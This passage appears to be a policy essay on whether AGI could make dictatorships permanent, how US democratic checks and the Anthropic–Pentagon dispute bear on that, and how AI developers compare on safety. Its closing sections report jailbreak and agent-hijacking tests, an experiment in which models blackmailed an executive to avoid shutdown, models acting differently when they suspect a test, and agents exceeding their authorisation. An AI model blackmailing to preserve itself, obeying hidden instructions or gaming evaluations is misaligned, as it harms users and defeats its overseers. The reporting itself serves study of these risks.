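Finally, no outsider could be strong enough to destroy the institution. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself. It would keep its computers in many places, so no single disaster could reach them all.

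### Where the argument could fail

The calculation with five copies holds only if the copies fail independently. Identical AI systems have identical flaws, so an argument or malicious code that corrupted one could corrupt them all at once. A ruler could use several different designs, but they might then interpret his wishes differently.

The ruler would also need to have solved alignment well enough for his AI to keep pursuing his aims for centuries, in circumstances he never imagined.

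A ruler might not want the kind of AI that would make his regime permanent. If it obeys whoever holds his office, his successor could reverse his policies, as Deng Xiaoping reversed many of Mao's. If it obeys a fixed set of values, he couldn't change them later, and the AI might decide that he had violated them. He could have it obey him while he lives and his recorded wishes after he dies. But that would mean training it to overrule a head of state, and a suspicious ruler might be unwilling to do that in case it overruled him.

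A dictator's AI might also change his mind by being a good adviser. Dictators tend to prefer loyal subordinates to able ones, and frightened subordinates hide bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. An AI could be both loyal and competent, so the ruler would make fewer disastrous mistakes and his regime would last longer. It might also tell him that his policies were failing or cruel, and some rulers would listen.

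Secure rulers might repress less. Caplan argues in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6* that regimes tend to soften with age, because revolutions bring violent true believers to power, while a stable regime attracts cautious opportunists, who vastly outnumber the believers after two generations. But this softening happens because the founders die and other people replace them, which AI could prevent. A milder regime also doesn't necessarily end sooner. The Chinese Communist Party became far less murderous after Mao and is still in power.

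*The easiest pathway to control is through executive power*, a post on LessWrong, grants that a leader's opponents could also use AI, to monitor him and coordinate against him. But it argues that a leader could first gain Stalin's or Mao's degree of control by fairly ordinary political means, and that increasingly powerful AI would then make that control permanent. If so, AI is useful to the opposition mainly before he has won, because afterwards he can decide who gets to use the data centres.

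The strongest objection seems to be that a regime in one country leaves the rest of the world free. Other countries could shelter its exiles, broadcast to its people and perhaps defeat it in a war. AGI would weaken some of these pressures, since the regime could innovate in isolation and might be too dangerous to attack. But its rivals would also have AGI, and it could still fall behind them. Caplan thinks totalitarianism would be most stable if it governed the whole world or a few totalitarian states divided the world. A single world government could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and its officials would have no direct evidence that a better way of life was possible.

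According to Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours considers the risk of perpetual totalitarianism much lower, but the two estimates are compatible because a regime could last a thousand years and still fall. Caplan also fears that people could bring about totalitarianism by turning to world government to prevent other catastrophes. 80,000 Hours thinks some increase in global cooperation is probably worth the risk.

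### Small yearly risks

A regime can last a very long time without being indestructible. If its chance of collapsing each year is *p*, its chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − *p*)^*t*.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Survives 50 years | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 36% | 13% | Almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 99% | 90% |

The risk of collapse would vary from year to year, rising when a leader dies or loses a war. But the table shows how far AGI would have to reduce it to make a dictatorship permanent. If a dictatorship now has a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year, cutting that chance twentyfold, to 0.1 per cent, would still leave it more likely than not to fall within a thousand years.

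Nobody knows how far AGI would cut an authoritarian regime's yearly risk of falling, and this uncertainty strengthens the case for concern. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that AGI leaves the yearly risk at 2 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance that it cuts the risk to 0.01 per cent. The regime then has about a 9 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, almost all of it from the less likely case. Someone who thinks lock-in is improbable can therefore still believe that it accounts for most of the long-run danger.

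Democracies also face a small risk each year of becoming dictatorships. If that risk were 0.5 per cent, a democracy would have less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years without interruption. At present it could recover, because dictatorships fall too. If each dictatorship had a 2 per cent chance a year of becoming a democracy, the country would spend about a fifth of its time under dictators in the long run.

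Now suppose AGI cut the dictatorship's yearly risk of falling to 0.01 per cent but left the democracy's at 0.5 per cent. In the long run the country would spend 98 per cent of its time under dictatorship, even if a democracy had built AGI first. Having the democracy come first would delay the first dictatorship by 200 years on average, which is well worth having but would not decide the whole future. If AGI cut both risks to 0.01 per cent, whichever kind of government came first would have a 90 per cent chance of still being in place a thousand years later.

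## Whether democratic checks would survive AGI

If AGI made dictatorships very hard to overthrow, the value of a democracy building it first would depend largely on whether that country stayed democratic. An American president now has to reckon with courts, Congress, elections, reporters and his own officials. These checks depend on many people doing their jobs against his wishes, since none of the checks can physically stop him. AGI could do many of those jobs instead.

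### How the checks work

Richard Nixon faced nearly all of these checks. In October 1973 he ordered the dismissal of the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate burglary. His attorney general and deputy attorney general refused and lost their posts, and the next official in line carried out the order. Mark Felt, the second most senior official at the FBI, had been secretly guiding reporters. In July 1974 the Supreme Court ordered Nixon to hand over recordings of his conversations. He obeyed and resigned about two weeks later, after Republican leaders warned him that he would lose an impeachment trial.

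Nixon might have burned the White House tapes, and the Supreme Court could not have stopped him. Even the marshals who carry out federal court orders work for the Justice Department, which answers to the president. Officials mostly obey judges, partly because a judge can fine or jail them for contempt. If AI ran the agencies, a judge would have far fewer people to threaten, and the president could pardon them. But developers could also build government software that carried out valid court orders without waiting for an official to decide whether to comply. AI could also help ordinary litigants find evidence that only an expensive law firm would find today.

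Congress's main power is over money. The Constitution doesn't let it fund the army for more than two years at a time, so a president who defied Congress would eventually have trouble paying his soldiers. He would have less trouble if machines had replaced most soldiers and the government earned its revenue from AI. Congress can also take several years to act, and Amodei points out that AI could go from an amusing toy to a country of geniuses in that time. AI could make legislators better at oversight, since a few staff with good models could read every contract the Pentagon signs, but they would need models about as good as the president's.

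Elections need the cooperation of thousands of local officials. After the 2020 election, Trump asked Georgia's secretary of state, a fellow Republican, to find enough votes to reverse the result there, but the secretary refused. More than 10,000 local authorities run American elections, so a president would find it hard to install obedient software in all of them. AGI may therefore threaten vote counting less than it threatens the other checks. The greater danger is that a president who lost would refuse to leave and use machines to guard the White House.

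Newspapers depend on people who will talk to them. If AI had done the work of Mark Felt's office at the FBI, the Washington Post's Watergate reporters would not have had him as a source. AI could also identify leakers by comparing what a newspaper printed with what each official had read. But it would help reporters analyze whatever did leak. Several hundred journalists spent about a year on the Panama Papers, a leak of 11.5 million documents about offshore companies. With AI, a small newspaper might be able to analyze a leak of that size.

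Dissenting officials are probably the check most at risk. When Nixon ordered the Watergate special prosecutor fired, the officials who refused left office, and someone else fired him. But their departure caused such an outcry that Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor, who pursued the White House tapes to the Supreme Court. If a president gave the same order to obedient AI, no one would refuse it, and there might be no outcry.

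### Why rulers shared power

Even without a crisis, democratic checks could weaken over decades if governments had less and less reason to care about their citizens. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that nineteenth-century elites gave ordinary people the vote because they feared revolution. The elites could have promised to share their wealth instead, but nobody would have trusted them to keep that promise after the threat passed, and the vote was harder to take back. Governments also needed soldiers. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, after millions had fought in the First World War, and America lowered its voting age to 18 during the Vietnam War.

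If people got the vote for these reasons, AGI could remove those reasons. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that a government that no longer needed its citizens could neglect them without consequences, and that this could happen without anyone planning a coup. Companies and agencies would hand over work to AI in steps that each made sense, and people who lost their wages would also have less influence over the politicians who could slow the process.

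The history doesn't fit this account perfectly. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, though it neither needed them as soldiers nor feared that they would revolt. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico, in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004), argue that many in the British elite wanted a larger electorate because it would make politicians spend more on public goods, such as sewers, and less on favours.

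People may need less leverage to keep a right than to win it. Pensioners can't go on strike or fight, but rich democracies spend a great deal on them, largely because they vote. Norway had been a democracy for decades when it struck oil in 1969, and the money didn't make its government unaccountable. This is a good reason to want AGI to arrive in a country that is already democratic. But Norwegians still staffed the army, the courts and the tax office after the discovery of oil, and AGI could replace people in those jobs too.

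### Amodei's safeguards

Amodei shares the fear that automated forces could obey unlawful orders. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he proposes four safeguards for democracies:

- Autonomous weapons should answer to courts and legislatures as well as to commanders. Judges or a legal panel could hold an off switch, or developers could train the weapons to recognise legitimate authority, or both.
- Governments should not use fully autonomous weapons against their own people.
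- Agencies should no longer be able to buy Americans' data in bulk from private companies and analyse it for surveillance.
- Anyone facing legal or regulatory action should have AI at least as capable as the government uses in the case.

The off switch matters most and seems the hardest to get right. It would work only if a judge learned in time that the drones were breaking the law and the president had left the switch connected. It might be safer if the weapons stopped working unless Congress or a court renewed their authorisation every few weeks, an arrangement modelled on the two-year limit on army funding. The Pentagon would object, with some reason, that a deadlock in Congress could then disarm the country.

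The ban on domestic use would be easier to enforce than the right to equally good AI, because the public would notice armed drones over Chicago, but a defendant wouldn't know how good the government's secret models were.

The Decoder reports that in January Amodei called mass surveillance and propaganda against a government's own population entirely illegitimate, and suggested that America might need a constitutional amendment. It adds that immigration officers use software from Palantir, an Anthropic partner, to track down migrants, and that Anthropic's products could therefore help strengthen autocracy at home.

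Amodei also wants the government to be able to block the release of dangerous models. He would limit this power to four kinds of risk and add protections against political favouritism. Without those protections, a president could block the models of any company that annoyed him.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The Pentagon's contracts for Claude had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill people without supervision, and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. On 24 February 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a "supply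 chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or force it to provide its services under the Defense Production Act. These facts are in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and about an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Agencies began to comply the same day on the basis of social media posts, and the Pentagon's four-page justification is dated three days later. The General Services Administration, an executive agency that had agreed to supply Claude to Congress and the courts as well, suspended all of Anthropic's models on its AI platform. A legislature that gets its AI through the executive could therefore lose access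 because of a dispute between the executive and the supplier.

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours so, as in 1973, someone else was willing to step in. Hegseth had told Anthropic's leaders that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, so one company's refusal was unlikely to deprive the government of surveillance or autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon had used two statutes against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* compares the rulings.

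| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person", even one with no bad intent |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Procedures that the Pentagon skipped | Important | Harmless |
| Result | Permanent injunction against the orders and the first label | The second label stays in force |

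In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She noted that a senior Pentagon official had told Amodei the two sides were "very close" to a deal the day after Hegseth formally declared the company a risk. A preliminary injunction had already suspended the government's measures for five months. Anthropic publicly defied the president, sued, and won a ruling that stopped most of his actions against it, which is good evidence that American courts still work.

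But Lin protected Anthropic's right to refuse without imposing its limits on the Pentagon, which could still choose a supplier that accepted both surveillance and autonomous weapons. She also rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

The appeals court gave the government much more latitude. It read ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). In April it had refused to suspend the label, partly because it didn't want judges managing how the military obtains AI during a conflict, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports. In a race to build AGI, a president could claim that national security was at stake in almost any decision.

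The ruling may also discourage developers from training AI to refuse illegal orders, which Davidson and colleagues consider one of the main protections against a coup. Anthropic can't alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has it, but the appeals court held that Claude's training could still constrain military operations. The court relied partly on an episode in which Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. A model trained to reject unlawful commands could give the Pentagon a similar reason to exclude its developer. The Pentagon would reply that it wants Claude only for lawful purposes, but the Pentagon itself would usually decide what was lawful. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the government may now be able to use this power against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its plans.

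Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He thinks a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but shouldn't keep control over lawful uses of a product the military depends on. The president, unlike Amodei, was elected. This argument would be stronger if Congress had decided how far the military could go. Anthropic was using a contract to supply limits that it believed the law lacked. The contract was a weak check anyway, because the company couldn't see what the military did with Claude.

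The dispute was still open in late November. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that American companies otherwise risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration filed its opposition on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Employees of OpenAI and Google, 149 former judges and a group of retired senior officers have filed briefs supporting Anthropic.

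The second label can keep Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts until the company wins its case. The government "only had to win once" (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). By late November the case had lasted nearly nine months. If AI were improving ten times as fast as it is now, it would in that time make more than seven years of progress at today's speed.

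### How far American democracy has declined

Anthropic's case is one dispute, but the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden tries to measure the whole system. According to Pew Research Center, it asks scholars and country experts to rate each country on areas such as elections, civil rights, and checks and balances. V-Dem combines their answers into a Liberal Democracy Index that runs from 0 to 1. America's score fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, according to the V-Dem Institute's *Release statement for version 16 of the V-Dem dataset*. The drop was about three times the next largest in any country and left America 51st out of 179.

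America has lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years, according to the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026*. V-Dem still classes it as an electoral democracy with free and fair elections. The damage is mostly to the checks on the president between elections, as Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* describes.

These scores are expert opinions, although V-Dem adjusts them statistically because some experts are harsher than others. Many of the experts are academics, and Trump's fights with universities may have affected their judgement. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng found that more objective measures, such as how often incumbents lose elections, showed little worldwide decline over the previous decade. They suggested that the experts might have become more pessimistic. Growing pessimism could explain a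 slow slide in many countries at once, but it less plausibly explains a sudden fall three times larger than any other.

China's score has been below 0.1 for decades, so the gap between the two countries on this index shrank by about a quarter in one year, though it remains very large. The speed of the fall is more worrying, because it happened while the president still depended on human officials, soldiers and taxpayers.

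### Laws, inquiries and a promise

American institutions have been more willing to restrain AI companies than the president's use of AI. Amodei writes that Anthropic helped pass transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and the Illinois law, SB 315, adds audits. The states didn't need the president's permission to pass these laws, which is itself a check. But in December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

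Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, began investigating OpenAI in September 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). That month, an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents, but it is much less likely to investigate the White House, since Trump dismissed both of its Democratic commissioners in March 2025.

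On 29 September, four days after Anthropic lost in the appeals court, it joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It may make the companies more careful, but its measures don't limit what the government can do with their AI. Trump also said he would choose the person who oversees the accord, which could give him more influence over the companies.

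### What restrains China's leaders

Even if American checks have weakened, executives who criticise the government still have far more protection in the United States than in China. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks the authorities had halted the stock-market listing of his company Ant Group, and he disappeared from public view for about three months. No Chinese court could have overruled the Party on his behalf. When Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, criticised the Pentagon, Anthropic sued it, and the next month he was at the White House discussing the company's newest model.

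Chinese citizens can sue local officials and sometimes win, but the judges answer to the Party, and the National People's Congress has never voted down a bill in a full session. Protest occasionally works. In late 2022 the government abandoned its zero-Covid policy soon after demonstrations in many cities.

The main restraint on a Chinese leader used to be other leaders. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping and his colleagues wanted to prevent another one-man dictatorship. The 1982 constitution limited the president to two terms, the members of the Politburo's Standing Committee made the most important decisions together, and senior officials began to retire at fairly predictable ages. Jiang Zemin gave up the party leadership in 2002, and his successor, Hu Jintao, in 2012. Xi Jinping has dismantled most of this. He abolished the term limit, took a third term as party leader in 2022, and filled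 the Standing Committee with his allies. In October 2025 the Party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission that commands the armed forces.

Purges like this suggest that Xi still worries about his generals, and so depends on them. If obedient AI ended that dependence, hardly any other check would remain. Collective leadership could return after Xi, though, and a committee sharing control of AGI would be less dangerous than one man controlling it alone.

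### Other democracies

On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament building. Legislators climbed over the fence and voted within hours to end martial law, the soldiers mostly avoided using force, and the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April. V-Dem reports that South Korean democracy improved significantly in 2025. In Brazil, the commanders of the army and the air force refused to support Jair Bolsonaro's attempt to stay in power after he lost the 2022 election, and the Supreme Court later sentenced him to 27 years in prison. The courts did well in both countries, but only after soldiers had held back, and robots in the soldiers' place might not have held back.

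Other democracies are declining along with America. Democracy Without Borders reports that V-Dem's ten new cases of countries moving towards autocracy include Britain, Italy, Croatia, Slovakia and Slovenia. One advantage of parliamentary systems over America's is that a governing party can replace its leader at any time, and British Conservatives forced out two prime ministers in 2022. But a British prime minister who keeps his party's support faces fewer obstacles than an American president, because British courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament.

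None of these countries is likely to build AGI first, but they might still restrain the one that does. Amodei wants every member of his coalition to adopt safeguards like his four, and America would presumably have to adopt them too. American companies also need Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories to get their most advanced chips, so allies could refuse to supply a president who had stopped obeying the courts. They would lose this power once America could make the chips without them, which AGI would probably help it do.

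## Whether developers and countries differ in AI safety

Courts, legislatures and allies may be able to restrain a president who has AGI, but they can do little about an AGI that has escaped its builder's control. For people who fear such an escape most, the importance of who builds AGI first depends on whether some builders are much more likely than others to keep control of it.

Nobody can measure that likelihood directly, because nobody has built AGI. Researchers instead look at what developers publish about their safety work, how well models resist misuse, and how often models do harmful things that nobody asked for. A developer can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A model that refuses to help criminals might still lie to its developer, and a company that publishes nothing might test its models carefully. Misbehaviour that nobody asked for bears most directly on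 loss of control, but is the hardest to compare.

### Published safety practice

The most thorough comparison of companies is the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Max Tegmark co-founded. The institute's staff collected public documents on nine companies and sent each one 35 questions. Five companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. The table gives the overall grades and the grades in three of the areas. "Current harms" includes safety benchmarks, incidents and military use, and "existential safety" covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

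| Company | Country | Overall | Score (out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | America | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | America | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | America | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | America | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | F |
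| xAI | America | F | 0.65 | D- | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The five American companies have an average safety grade of 1.78, and the three Chinese ones average 0.74. But Anthropic and xAI, both American, are about two points apart, nearly twice the gap between the national averages. The company with the lowest grade comes from a democracy with strict AI laws. So you would learn more about safety from knowing which company built AGI than from knowing which country did. Still, the American companies closest to the frontier have the best grades, so if an American company built AGI first, it would probably be one of them.

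The Chinese companies get their best grades on current harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba beat Meta. Much of the evidence in that category is about how models behave. The Chinese companies fall further behind in areas where reviewers depend on what a company chooses to publish. The Future of Life Institute admits that it often can't distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice, and that it can't verify what companies tell it. It had too little information to grade how well the companies protect their models from theft, which would matter a great deal for AGI. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the grades don't certify how safely any particular model performs.

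Two of the 37 indicators also reward companies for cooperating or agreeing with the institute. One is whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire. The other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. But the reviewers could give both indicators as little weight as they liked. A bigger limitation is that the evidence stops on 3 June, before the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI's grades don't take the attack into account.

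No company got more than a D+ for existential safety, the area that matters most here, and the reviewers called the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate". The index also warns of "safety-washing", in which companies advertise their products as safer than the alternatives although the products hardly differ on the largest risks. If that is right, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI may reflect how openly the two companies report more than how likely each is to lose control of AGI.

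A company would probably use its first AGI internally before selling it, perhaps for months, and outsiders know least about this period. Only OpenAI told the institute how its external testing relates to internal use, and it said that many of its employees were already using the model before external testing finished. OpenAI's leaders can also overrule its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, the reviewers couldn't tell whether anyone other than senior executives could halt a deployment. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the four companies with the best grades have all weakened or dropped their promises to pause.

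### Safety work in China

Only three of China's 13 leading AI developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, according to Anthropic's policy paper on the competition with China. None had published tests of whether their models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic was arguing for tighter restrictions on these companies, so it had reason to choose unflattering evidence, but the low grades in the index support the same conclusion.

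The Future of Life Institute has since credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' misaligned tendencies, and Z.ai with building some safety research into its products. Z.ai also answered the questionnaire, unlike xAI and Mistral. But none of the three Chinese companies in the index had published a safety framework like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The reviewers thought Z.ai's and Alibaba's ratings on this owed more to Chinese regulation than to the companies' own efforts. They described leaving existential safety to the government as "complete passivity".

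In July 2025 two other Chinese organisations, the Beijing AI safety consultancy Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, published a safety framework for the most advanced models. It proposes "red lines" that a model must never cross and "yellow lines" that would give early warning. It covers hacking, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, much as the American companies' frameworks do. Two months later, a Chinese standards committee added loss of control to the risks in its national framework for AI safety. These documents show that Chinese experts take the danger seriously, but they don't show that DeepSeek or Moonshot would delay a model because of it.

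The Chinese government may also know more about its companies than it tells the public. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, regularly tests Chinese models and published results for 15 of them in July 2025. Its tests have found serious risks, but it usually doesn't say which model had which problem, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A Chinese company could therefore be doing much safety work that foreigners don't see.

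It could also be doing very little. Even if the work is good, secrecy makes it less useful, because independent researchers can't find mistakes in tests they haven't read. American companies have a real advantage here, though smaller than their grades suggest. One reviewer noted that even Anthropic has no independent audit.

### Resistance to misuse

In September 2025, CAISI, the American government's testing centre, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. When the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of writing prompts to get round a model's restrictions, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

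CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. Agents based on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the attacker's instructions as agents based on the leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over users' passwords.

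The American government was hardly a neutral judge. Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates". Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, objects that CAISI didn't include older American models and that DeepSeek's models were easier to jailbreak because the company had spent less on safety training. The first objection is reasonable, since GPT-5 came out about ten weeks after the DeepSeek model, but ten weeks of progress probably can't explain such a large gap. The second mostly supports CAISI's case, because if a company spends less on safety when money is short, that is a good reason to worry about it winning a race.

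Hartford also says that OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss, is very easy to jailbreak. This suggests that part of the gap is between open and closed models rather than between China and America. A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter every request and answer, but anyone who downloads a model can run it without those filters. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* says that CAISI ran the models on its own machines, but this can only be true of the open ones, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of GPT-5 or Opus 4.

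Newer tests show that Chinese developers differ from one another. In July 2026 CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with 30 malicious requests about hacking, and the model refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. When CAISI's own software searched for new hijacking attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open models but not as long as the closed American ones. It did worse when the malicious purpose was less obvious, refusing none of ten tasks that involved turning a software flaw into a working attack. It answered sensitive questions about biology more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese ones. In these tests, reported in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI kept the American companies' filters on and added none to the Chinese models.

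That choice is fair for measuring what a criminal could do with each model, since he would face the filters on Claude but could run GLM-5.2 without any. It is less fair for comparing how well each company trained its model to refuse.

DeepSeek has apparently improved much less. *Security Stress Test*, a May 2026 study published by the research group FAR.AI, got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards 98 to 100 per cent of the time. A jailbreak posted on social media for the previous model worked unchanged on the new one. Neo Research, another testing group, found that an even older trick also worked on DeepSeek's model but not on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max or Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that publishes news.

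Moonshot's record is mixed. The British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, examined its next model, Kimi K3, before its planned open release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to write exploits or attack a simulated company network, and that it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes were mainly testing skill and had switched off the American models' filters to measure it, so the results don't show how much more willing Kimi K3 was to help than those models.

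Resistance to jailbreaks is weak evidence about whether a company could control AGI. It helps prevent users from misusing a model, and a company that kept its AGI to itself would have no outside users. But if the first builder released its AGI for anyone to download, terrorists could remove the safeguards, however good they were. Who builds AGI first could then matter enormously, even if the AGI had no bad aims of its own. Chinese companies have made far more of their best models downloadable than American companies have, although Anthropic says that Chinese companies are starting to keep their best models private.

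Hijacking matters more for control. A company with AGI would use thousands of AI agents for research, and they would read many documents written by other people. If a foreign spy could take over those agents with a sentence hidden in a document, the company might lose control of its AGI even if the AGI had no goals of its own.

### Misaligned behaviour

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and other developers. The researchers put each model in charge of a fictional company's email and gave it a harmless goal, such as promoting American industry. The emails showed that an executive was going to shut the model down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. The model had no instructions to act on either fact, but it could send emails, including one threatening to expose the affair.

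Most of the models blackmailed the executive in at least some runs. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Two other OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, often misunderstood the scenario. When the researchers adapted it for them, o3 blackmailed the executive in only 9 per cent of runs and o4-mini in only 1 per cent.

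These figures don't support the idea that American developers make better-behaved AI. DeepSeek's model was no worse than most of the others, and a model from Anthropic, which has the best grade in the index, shared the highest rate. OpenAI's models seem to have differed more from one another than the leading models of different companies did, although the change of scenario makes that comparison imprecise. Anthropic deserves some credit for the good practice of publishing results that made its own model look terrible, but publishing them isn't evidence that the model behaves well.

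The scenario was very artificial: the researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being shut down, and put the compromising information where the models could hardly miss it. Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail 55 per cent of the time when it wrote that the situation was real, and 7 per cent of the time when it wrote that it was in a test. So a low rate in an experiment like this might only mean that a model is good at recognising experiments. The problem is worse for newer models, whose training data may include articles about the study.

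Recent comparisons of misaligned behaviour across developers are scarce and don't agree. In a test of deception among open models, Z.ai's GLM-5 had the lowest rate, about 15 per cent, while OpenAI's two gpt-oss models had rates of 47 and 59 per cent. But the OpenAI models were about six months older, and the test didn't include the company's best models, which are closed. By contrast, Claude 4.5 Opus did best in another comparison, after which Clement Neo, a co-founder of Neo Research, said that Western companies had invested more in alignment research while Chinese companies had concentrated on capability benchmarks, MEXC reports. One reason for the shortage of good comparisons, according to Stanford's annual AI Index, is that developers rarely report alignment tests on a common set of benchmarks (quoted in AI News).

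Companies with good reputations have also had safety failures outside experiments. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all went beyond what people had authorised. OpenAI and Anthropic, which came first and second in the index, built the agents that broke into other organisations' systems.

Such incidents show that the companies with the best published safety practices can't yet reliably keep their agents within bounds, but counting incidents won't show which company is the most dangerous. The leading developers have the most capable agents and test them on hacking, so they have more opportunities for something to go badly wrong. They may also be more likely to notice and report incidents. The lack of similar reports about Chinese agents could mean that those agents behave better, that they are less capable, or that their developers don't disclose incidents.

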